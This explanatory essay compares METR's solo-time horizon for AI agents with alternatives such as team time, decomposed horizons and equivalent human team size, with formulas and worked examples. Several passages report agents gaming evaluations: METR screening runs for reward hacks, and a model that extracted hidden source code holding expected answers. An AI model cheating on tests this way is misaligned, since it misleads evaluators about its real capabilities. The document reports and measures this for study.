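# Measuring AI capability by equivalent human team size rather than task duration

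## What does a time horizon measure?

The time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own, where the length of a task is the time a skilled person would need for it. If a system succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a professional two hours, its time horizon is two hours. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025, and it is now probably the best-known single measure of AI progress. The definition assumes a person working alone, but teams carry out most long projects, and some researchers have asked whether AI capability should also be measured by how many coordinated people a system can stand in for.

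METR tests agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to carry out a task. Software that METR calls a scaffold gives the model its instructions. It then repeatedly lets the model run commands or edit files and returns the results, until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or text.

A task's total work is the number of person-hours it requires, where a person-hour is one hour of one person's work. Calendar time is how long the job lasts from start to finish. An engineer who spends a forty-hour week on a program puts in forty person-hours. Five engineers who each spend eight hours on it also put in forty, but they finish in one working day if the work splits cleanly and nobody has to wait for anybody else. For someone working alone, every extra hour of work delays the finish by an hour. METR uses solo time, the number of working hours one skilled person needs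 to complete a task alone. A one-month task in METR's sense is 167 hours of work, not the 700-odd hours in a calendar month.

### From tasks to a number

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, usually count how many problems out of a fixed set a model solves. New models soon solve nearly all of them, and the test can then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that he and his colleagues wanted one scale that would hold over many years. They chose to measure the length of tasks rather than the expertise they require, because models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can, yet failed at chores not much harder than booking a flight. Rein thought the time a task takes someone who already has the expertise was more closely related to the number of actions it requires,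 and so perhaps to agency in general, though he was tentative about this. The host, Daniel Filan, worried that this measure hides real differences in difficulty, since multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take a competent person the same couple of minutes. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out that sort of difficulty.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and thirty hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. For example, picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of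 a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing financial trades to run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

A program can check the answer to every task. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work, which matters a great deal when the subject is teams. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements, METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because the problems could be divided among a thousand people. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

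Next, people do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of experience on average. These people knew their field but had not seen the particular problem or its code before, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer. People who already know the code can be much faster. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers.

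METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts only, which stops one very slow person from dominating the figure. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. When METR has no usable timing, which happens more often with long tasks, it uses an expert's estimate.

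In the original paper, each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the threshold for success was human performance. How long the agent takes does not affect the score. METR's staff also check the runs for reward hacks, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and re-score them if necessary.

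The last step is to fit a curve. Kwa and colleagues model an agent's chance of success, *p*, on a task whose human time is *t* as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Fitting the formula to an agent's results gives two quantities, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, doubling the length lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether the task goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

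OpenAI's model o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The paper's 80% horizons are roughly a fifth of its 50% horizons, so o3's would be about 22 minutes. The formula therefore has to give 0.8 when *h* is five times *t*, which makes β about 0.86 with natural logarithms. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, the logarithm of 110/480 is −1.47, multiplying by 0.86 gives about −1.27, and σ(−1.27) is 0.22. The curve therefore predicts that o3 would complete such a task a little more than one time in five.

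An agent that succeeds half the time may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the horizon depends partly on which tasks an agent can do at all and partly on how reliably it does them.

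The formula also assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, which is only roughly true. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, allowing a curve instead of a straight line, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

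### Where the measure stands

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that as of November 2026, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days for one person. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

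GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The best public models had horizons of about an hour in early 2025 and about two hours that September. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or just under seven months. That is a little more than threefold growth a year, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to tenfold growth a year.

Single values are much less certain than the trend. In December 2025, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite had few very long tasks left that could distinguish between strong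 models. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite gave no reliable values above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer tasks.

The choice of human timings adds further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of these timings. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It therefore seems reasonable to trust the growth rate considerably more than the figure of 27.

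### What the hours count

An agent's time horizon is measured in human working time, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that the agent can work unattended for 27 hours. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, made this correction in a January 2026 note for METR. He wrote that the horizon of AI agents is "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" with a 50% success rate, where serial means one hour after another. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error. If an agent finished a two-hour task in twenty minutes, METR would still count it as a two-hour task.

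An employer also can't hand over every job shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and Kwa thinks METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. An agent with twice the horizon may need a person's help half as often, but each failure will probably be more complicated and take more labour to fix.

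Kwa's remarks on very long tasks bear most directly on team size. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. Kwa says a three-year horizon could mean that the agent can replace someone on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do that person's job with no feedback. He thinks there is no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person. A three-year horizon would also compare the AI with a kind of worker almost nobody employs, since people rarely spend three years on a task alone, as they often do for three days, outside a few kinds of scholarship.

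The number of workers raises a similar difficulty. Suppose two software projects would each take one skilled person 800 hours, or nearly five months. In the first, eight people could build eight parts side by side and join them up within a month. In the second, each step depends on the result of the one before, so seven extra people would have little to do. METR excludes tasks that split trivially, but it would probably admit both projects, since even in the first the parts have to fit together at the end. Both would be recorded as 800-hour tasks, and success at either would count the same towards an agent's horizon. As Nguyen and Fithian describe the data behind the plot, the entry for each attempt includes the AI, the task, the run, whether the run succeeded, and the human time, but not how many people could have shared the task.

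## Why might one person's working time mislead for long tasks?

How well a project can be divided among people probably matters more as tasks get longer. Cotra argued this in March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6's results had cast doubt on her forecasts. In January she had expected the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. But in February Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. Cotra wondered whether the whole concept of a time horizon might start to break down once horizons reach several weeks of full-time work.

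### Longer tasks divide more easily

Suppose a programmer spends an hour working out why one test fails. In principle, one person could write the print statement, a second read the error message and a third change the faulty line. Somebody would still have to keep track of everything that came before and the exact state of the code, because the right next step depends on both.

A simple browser game takes about eight hours to build. It has separate parts, but they keep interfering with each other. Whoever writes the rules needs to know how the graphics work, and whoever handles the player's input ends up changing the main loop. Cotra thinks the fastest way is probably for one person to build the whole game in a day.

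With a month-long application, by contrast, one person can build the checkout while another builds the panel for managing stock. Even someone working alone may do better with a design document and a list of separate jobs. Projects that take several person-years nearly always can and should be split among a team.

Cotra concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long the way fixing a simple bug is intrinsically an hour long. Most big software projects look to her like "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", much as a school arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred 30-second tasks. METR already excludes tasks like the arithmetic test from its suite, but Cotra thinks divisibility is a matter of degree and that ordinary long projects are also highly divisible.

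If this held completely, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, so their time horizon would in effect be unlimited. Some agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, others would carry out the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that no agent had to understand the whole project. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, but she thinks it might for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are much cheaper and more patient than people and could do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams do.

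### Team time

Cotra credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham (she calls him Tom and links to an account named "testingham"), with proposing an alternative measure called team time. This is the calendar time a large, coordinated team of skilled people needs for a task, and he suggested it might be a better proxy for the task's intrinsic difficulty than solo time. For the failing test, the two are the same. Cotra says they had been very similar throughout METR's suite, whose tasks then ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours. But a large team might need only months for a project that would take one person five years.

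Cunningham's idea also leads to a prediction, which is that solo-time horizons should start to grow faster than exponentially. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, while under faster-than-exponential growth each doubling takes less time than the last. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose AI systems improve steadily in team time, doubling every four months, and suppose longer tasks divide better and better:

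| Month | Team-time horizon | Solo time of the same task | Growth in solo time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours | |
| 4 | 20 hours | 40 hours | 4 times |
| 8 | 40 hours | 320 hours | 8 times |
| 12 | 80 hours | 5,120 hours | 16 times |

The solo-time horizon doubles every two months at first, then about every 40 days, then every month, although nothing about the AI's progress in team time has changed. More generally, if the team-time horizon grows at a rate *g*, then

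$$\text{growth rate of the solo-time horizon} = \frac{g}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{d\log(\text{team time})}{d\log(\text{solo time})}$$

Here ε is roughly the percentage by which team time rises when solo time rises by 1%. For short tasks it is 1, so the two horizons grow by the same percentage. In the table, its average falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4.

The prediction therefore depends on ε continuing to fall. If a team could do every long project in a tenth of the solo time, ε would still be 1 and the solo-time horizon would double only as often as before. If ε dropped to a half and stayed there, the solo-time horizon would double twice as often, but at a steady rate. The prediction also assumes that AI progress is steady when measured in team time, and nobody has yet measured team times for a suite of tasks.

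Faster growth could also have other causes. In the January note for METR (2026), Kwa accepted that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Forecasts depend heavily on when and how sharply this happens. In one AI Futures Project model, changing the parameter for this speed-up moves the arrival of the first fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. A sudden acceleration would therefore be consistent with Cunningham's conjecture, but it wouldn't show that divisible tasks were the cause.

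### Very large tasks in short shifts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen agents do well on projects far longer than METR's tasks. His post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software engineering (SWE) tasks that need no new ideas and have results that are easy to check. He estimated that, as of 1 March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon on such tasks of somewhere between a month and several years, on a budget roughly equal to what a person would cost. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, while he had previously expected a factor of four. He expected the 50% horizon to reach years to decades by the end of the year, but the 90% horizon to be much lower, more like hours or days.

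Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write a set of tests and then spend a huge amount of time improving its program against them. When the agent makes a bad decision, a test fails and the agent tries again, so few mistakes ruin the project. An agent that keeps noticing and repairing its own errors could in principle continue indefinitely. He believes progress on these tasks is already well into faster-than-exponential growth.

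He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years each. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, occasionally reminded the agents to keep going, and got what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, the agents' program matched or nearly matched a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

A commenter on the post doubted that such tasks were really so long. The commenter argued that when an AI can use almost unlimited computation on a project, one should ask how small *T* could be if an unlimited supply of people had to finish it working only *T* hours each. Suppose the job is to write a replacement for an existing program, with the original and a full set of tests available. A newcomer with only a few days can pick a failing test, see how the original behaves, write the missing piece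 and rerun the tests to check that nothing else has broken, and the next person can do the same. Searching for security holes is similar, since different people can look in different places and then follow up the best leads.

The commenter therefore thought the real horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week. A giant team of newcomers would make many mistakes in areas the tests did not cover, and its code would be hard to maintain. AI-written replacements fail in roughly the same ways. The commenter expected less impressive results from AI on tasks that would be hard to delegate to such a team.

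Another of Greenblatt's trials seems to support this. He gave the same system an AI research task that was also easy to check but involved improving something already well optimised. The system made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. Ease of checking cannot explain why it did so much less here than on the software projects, where it managed months of work. However, this was only one task, and it was a hard one.

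Greenblatt agreed that the horizon in the commenter's sense was probably a few days, and he made the definition more precise. An AI has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each get one week on the project before somebody replaces them. The team can use at most about 100 times the labour the task would normally require. For a 1,000-hour project, that is 100,000 hours, or 2,500 people working forty hours each. Greenblatt added this cap because, with unlimited labour, people on very short shifts might finish almost anything by trial and error.

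A decomposed horizon of one week could matter much more than an ordinary horizon of one week. An agent with an ordinary one-week horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a week-long task. An agent with a decomposed one-week horizon can replace a long succession of people working one-week shifts, who together might complete a project that would take one person years. Greenblatt thought this could speed up AI research a lot, but he was unsure how much a heavily divided research project could achieve, even with far more labour.

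He also had doubts about the measure. AI systems may become better than people at leaving notes for one another and picking up a project from written records, which would make people on short shifts a poor comparison. A decomposed horizon is also harder to translate into practical effects. As one alternative, he suggested keeping the ordinary horizon and estimating it separately for different kinds of task.

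Team time and the decomposed horizon can differ for the same project. For example, a project might consist of a hundred one-day experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Even a large team would need a hundred days, so the team time is long. But if everybody keeps good notes, a different person could run each experiment, so the decomposed horizon would be only a day.

### Work that resists division

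Cotra's most concrete objection to her own argument is that dividing a project is also work. She says it might take two months to split a six-month project so cleanly that people who don't see the whole project could do every part. Two months is about 330 working hours, far too long for an agent with an 80-hour horizon. The agents could share that planning only if it could also be split cleanly.

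People on a project also share an understanding of it that the tickets don't record, and Cotra thinks even highly organised teams benefit a lot from this. Greenblatt's agents often made mistakes that would have been obvious to a person who knew little about the project, sometimes because they had lost track of the project as a whole. He expected that fifteen minutes of advice a day from a person would help them a lot. He also says some software is hard to build piece by piece, such as distributed systems and programs that rely on difficult algorithms.

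Some discoveries may be impossible to split up. Cotra thinks that a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough may be doing a real year-long task. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar point about research at the AI developer Anthropic. If AI has made its researchers' labour ten times more productive, she writes, one should imagine each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, rather than a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much done as one. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much no matter how many people it hired.

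If extra people cannot shorten a piece of research, its team time stays long, so this doesn't count against team time as a measure. But it does suggest that solo time and team time differ less in research than in building applications. If so, faster-than-exponential growth on large software projects would be weak evidence that the same is about to happen in research.

### Horizons since March 2026

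Cotra wrote in March that if Cunningham was right, solo-time horizons should begin to accelerate "about now". She guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite, if METR could still measure it. That would require almost no acceleration, since doubling every 3.6 months would take the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in early February to 96 hours by the end of December.

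METR's old suite soon became too short to test either claim, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that lists METR's values as of October, gives 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, from March. It gives 17.4 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55.1) for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April.

Cheating then made the next result unusable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In its June report on the model, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. By June, a model had therefore passed Cotra's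 100 hours only if cheating counted as success.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported the current maximum of 27 hours, on new tasks. At face value, this is far short of 100 hours and close to the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January and later decided was much too conservative. The growth rate shows no acceleration either. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is close to Greenblatt's estimate of roughly 3.5 months for 2025. METR's earlier fit to models released since 2023 gave 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158 that includes the new figure.

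Horizons on everyday work also show little sign of a sudden jump. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that OpenAI and Google found on their internal work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from the same models' scores on a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. But much of this work is messy, so it may tell us little about the well-specified projects on which Greenblatt saw the fastest progress.

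The change of suite weakens the test considerably. The 17.4 hours in April and the 27 in November come from different suites and don't form one series. Treating them as one would imply a doubling time of around eleven months, which is inconsistent with the 3.6 months that METR reports. If the new tasks are harder for an AI than old tasks that take a human the same time, 27 hours on the new suite could correspond to much more on the old one, and Cotra's guess was about tasks like the old ones.

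METR's choice of tasks could also hide the effect that Cunningham predicted. Kwa says benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, and METR leaves out tasks that are trivial to split up. If agents do best on long tasks that divide easily, as Greenblatt's commenter believed, both practices tend to exclude those tasks. The horizon on the remaining tasks could grow steadily while the horizon on ordinary large software projects grew much faster.

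A more direct test would use the curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to convert human time into difficulty for an AI. If Cunningham is right, the curve should flatten for tasks that take one person weeks or months, because extra length would add little difficulty. The fitted curve was close to a straight line above 30 minutes, but the old suite had almost no tasks long enough to show this flattening. METR's longer tasks make the test possible in principle, if the human times are accurate.

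According to Kwa, Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks in the original suite had no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, which could hide real acceleration.

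## How can an equivalent human team be defined?

An AI system's equivalent team size is the smallest number of coordinated skilled people who would match its result on the same task by the same deadline. Two older schemes for rating very capable AI are based on a similar idea.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a mind far above the human level could take, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at ordinary work.

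Collective superintelligence is the form closest to a team. Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people, but AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* treats companies as a weaker case of the same thing. A company can design every part of a smartphone, which is far beyond any one person, as long as the work can be split into parts that people do in parallel.

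The reading-group guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. A group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication, and its members don't work any faster. For example, someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. The guide mentions that a group might still do better in some cases because its members bring different knowledge and approaches.

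Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, adds a time limit to the comparison with people, calling a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t*. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system.

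Ngo expected the first 100*t*-AGIs to be far better than any person at tasks that take only time *t*. To describe such systems, he added the number of people to the definition. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI outperforms any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

Unlike equivalent team size, Ngo's scheme covers most cognitive tasks at once and limits only the people's time. He says in the comments that the whole point is to compare what an AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. He also left out the number of AI copies, because he expected that an AI able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Equivalent team size gives the AI and the people the same deadline,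 so the AI's speed and the number of copies both matter.

One commenter objected that tasks of the same length can differ enormously. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. The commenter thought AI might soon manage the summary but that today's kind of language model would never manage the research, and suggested that this was related to how easily the reading could be split up. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, though he expected it to happen closer together in time than one would otherwise think.

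### Total work and critical path

Computer scientists have a standard way to describe how far a job can be split. Westrick's (2025) lecture notes, *The Work-Span Cost Model*, represent a computation as a diagram with a dot for each step and an arrow from each step to any step that has to wait for it. The work, *W*, is the number of dots, which is also the time a single processor needs. The span, *S*, is the length of the longest path along the arrows, also called the critical path. No number of processors can finish in less time than *S*.

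The same diagram works for people if each dot is an hour of labour. Suppose a report requires three site visits of two hours each, in any order, and then four hours of writing by one person. The total work is ten hours, and the critical path (one visit plus the writing) is six. One person needs ten hours. Two people need eight, because one of them has to make two visits. Three people need six, and a fourth would have nothing to do.

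If *T*ₙ is the shortest time in which *n* people can finish, and coordinating them costs nothing, then

$$\max\left(S,\ \frac{W}{n}\right)\ \le\ T_n\ \le\ S+\frac{W-S}{n}$$

The lower limit holds because nobody can shorten the critical path and *n* people put in at most *n* hours of work per hour. The upper limit comes from a short proof in Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). With unlimited workers, the job would take *S* rounds, with all the steps in a round done at the same time. With only *n* workers, a round of 10 one-hour steps takes 10/*n* hours, rounded up, so four workers would need three hours rather than two and a half. Rounding up adds at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of an hour per round, and summing this over *S* rounds gives the formula.

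The upper limit matches Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from extra processors when a fixed share of a program has to run on one processor, if that share is *S*/*W*. Amdahl's law describes a job in which everybody waits while one worker completes the critical path, and then the remaining work splits evenly among the whole team. In many jobs, some of the other work can be done alongside the critical path, so the team finishes sooner.

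The critical path also depends on how people choose to do the job. Brent's main result concerns arithmetic expressions so deeply nested that each operation has to wait for the one before. An expression with 1,024 numbers would take 1,023 steps, however many processors were available. Brent showed how to rewrite any such expression so that enough processors can evaluate it in about 40 steps, although the new version may contain up to ten times as many operations. A human team can also do extra work to finish sooner. For example, it can test five designs at once and discard four, instead of testing them one at a time until one works. *T*ₙ should therefore be the team's time using the fastest method available to it, and a critical path of 900 hours means that no method takes less than 900 hours.

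### Where the four measures fit

Solo time is *T*₁, which equals *W*. METR's time horizon measures each task by this number alone. Team time is *T*ₙ for a large *n*, and it approaches *S* as the team grows if coordination takes no time.

Cotra's argument that longer tasks divide more easily is then a claim that *S*/*W* falls as *W* increases. Westrick's example, adding up a list of numbers, is an extreme case. One can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand numbers take 999 additions in 10 rounds, and a million take 999,999 in 20, so the total work grows a thousandfold while the critical path doubles. Large software projects presumably divide much less neatly.

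The decomposed time horizon depends on how much work handovers add, which the diagram leaves out. Brent assumes that processors can pass results to each other instantly, but a person who takes over a half-finished project has to learn what the last person knew. Let *W*(*T*) be the total work when nobody may stay on the project for more than *T* hours. It rises as shifts get shorter, because more newcomers have to read the notes and some of them repeat old mistakes. People on shifts of length *T* can do the task if *W*(*T*) stays within the allowed labour, which is about 100 times *W*. The length of the critical path doesn't affect this condition, which is why the hundred one-day experiments had a decomposed horizon of only a day.

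For equivalent team size, one starts from the AI's time and works back to a number of people. Suppose an AI takes *D* hours to produce some result, and let *T*ₙ be the time *n* skilled people need to produce a result at least as good. The equivalent team size is

$$N(D)=\min\{\,n : T_n\le D\,\}$$

and it is undefined if no *n* satisfies the condition. With Brent's upper limit as the team's time, this becomes

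$$N(D)=\left\lceil\frac{W-S}{D-S}\right\rceil \quad\text{for } D>S$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole person. The upper limit is the cautious choice, because a team of this size is certain to finish in time if coordination is free and nobody sits idle while a step is ready.

### Two tasks of 1,000 hours

Suppose tasks A and B would each take one skilled person 1,000 working hours, or about six months. Task A's critical path is 900 hours, and task B's is 40.

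If an AI finishes B in 50 hours, the equivalent team is 960/10, or 96 people. If it takes 100 hours, the equivalent team is 960/60, or 16 people. If an AI finishes A in 50 hours, no human team is equivalent, since even a million people would need 900 hours. The table shows how the equivalent team size changes with the AI's time.

| AI finishes in | Solo time divided by deadline, rounded up | Equivalent team, task A | Equivalent team, task B |
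|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 910 hours | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 500 hours | 2 | none | 3 |
| 100 hours | 10 | none | 16 |
| 50 hours | 20 | none | 96 |
| 41 hours | 25 | none | 960 |
| 40 hours | 25 | none | none |

Saying that an AI is worth 96 people therefore means little without naming the task and the deadline. The number also becomes very sensitive to the AI's speed as the deadline approaches the length of the critical path. On task B, halving the AI's time from 100 hours to 50 raises the equivalent team from 16 people to 96. If the AI's time halved again, it would have no equivalent team. Cutting the AI's time by 1% raises the team size by about *D*/(*D* − *S*) per cent, which is 1.7% at 100 hours but 5% at 50.

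Small errors in the critical path affect the team size just as much. The 50-hour result would be equivalent to a team of 191 people if B's critical path were 45 hours instead of 40, and 49 people if it were 30. Estimating the team size even to within a factor of two would require knowing the critical path of a six-month project to within a few hours.

The choice of people has a similar effect. Ngo wanted to compare AI with experts, because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. He doubted that the exact threshold for an expert would matter much, but it can change the team size a lot. Suppose 96 outside contractors could finish task B in 50 hours, and the code's maintainers did every step five times as fast, which is the low end of the gap METR found on its own software. Then *W* would be 200 hours and *S* would be 8, and five maintainers could finish within the same 50 hours.

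So far, every hour in the example has been a working hour. But an AI can run day and night, and 50 hours on the clock is about two days. Someone who works eight hours a day puts in about 16 hours in that time, which is less than B's critical path, so no team working those hours could match the AI. People could match it by working in shifts, if newcomers can pick up the work quickly enough. If handovers took no time, keeping 96 posts filled around the clock would take three eight-hour shifts, or 288 people. The same AI result could therefore be equivalent to 96 people, 288 people or no team, depending on what "the same deadline" means.

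### Speed, copies and skill

All three of Bostrom's forms can produce the same team size. A single agent that works 20 times as fast as a person would finish B's 1,000 hours of work in 50 hours, which makes it equivalent to 96 people. A group of 96 agents working at human speed would also finish in 50 hours if coordinating took no time. So would a single agent working at human speed if it found a shortcut that needed only 50 hours of work. A mixture can give the same result, such as four agents that each work 5.6 times as fast as a person.

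Task A can distinguish some of these systems. The single fast agent would finish it in 50 hours, which is faster than any human team could, so it has no equivalent team. The 96 agents at human speed would need about 901 hours because they would have to wait for the critical path as people do, so they would again be equivalent to 96 people. An agent that relies on shortcuts might or might not find one. If an AI finishes a task faster than any human team could, it must be doing the steps on the critical path faster or using a method with a shorter critical path.

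Speed also depends on the hardware. METR does not publish how long agents take on its tasks, because this varies greatly with the company that hosts the model and with the exact setup. An AI that takes 100 hours to do task B would be equivalent to a team of 16 people. On chips twice as fast, it would be equivalent to 96, although its answers and its time horizon would be the same.

An equivalent team can also fail to exist because no group of people is capable enough. If an AI finds a proof that no group of people could find by the deadline, the set of suitable teams is empty, just as it is for task A at 50 hours. Adding more people of the same kind may not help with a problem that none of them understands. This is a narrow form of Bostrom's quality superintelligence. The term "undefined" covers both this case and the case in which people could do the work, but not by the deadline.

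### Is team size just solo time divided by the deadline?

A sceptic could reply that this is needlessly complicated, because an AI that needs 50 hours to do what takes one person 1,000 hours does the work of 20 people.

This is sometimes right, and an exact accounting shows when. *Parallel Work Inflation, Memory Effects, and their Empirical Analysis* (2017) criticises the work and span model for giving only an upper limit on the running time and for ignoring any extra work that running in parallel creates. It replaces the limit with an equation. Leaving aside the cost of scheduling, the time on *n* processors is the original work, the idle time and the extra work, added together and divided by *n*. For a team that finishes exactly at the deadline, this rearranges to

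$$n=\frac{W+I+F}{D}$$

where *I* is the total time people spend idle and *F* is the extra work. The sceptic's formula is correct if *I* and *F* are both close to zero. On task B, 96 people present for 50 hours supply 4,800 person-hours. Only 1,000 of these are work, and the other 3,800 are waiting. The 16 people who finish in 100 hours supply 1,600 person-hours and spend 600 of them waiting.

Idle time is small if the critical path is short compared with the deadline. If coordination takes no time and the critical path is at most 5% of the deadline, even Brent's cautious limit gives a team no more than about 5% larger than the sceptic's, apart from rounding. METR's example of looking for needles in a ten-million-word haystack has about as short a critical path as a task can have. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 667 hours to read the text. If an AI took ten hours, it would be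 equivalent to 67 people, and accounting for the critical path or anything else would change that number little. The sceptic's formula therefore works best on the easily divided tasks that METR leaves out.

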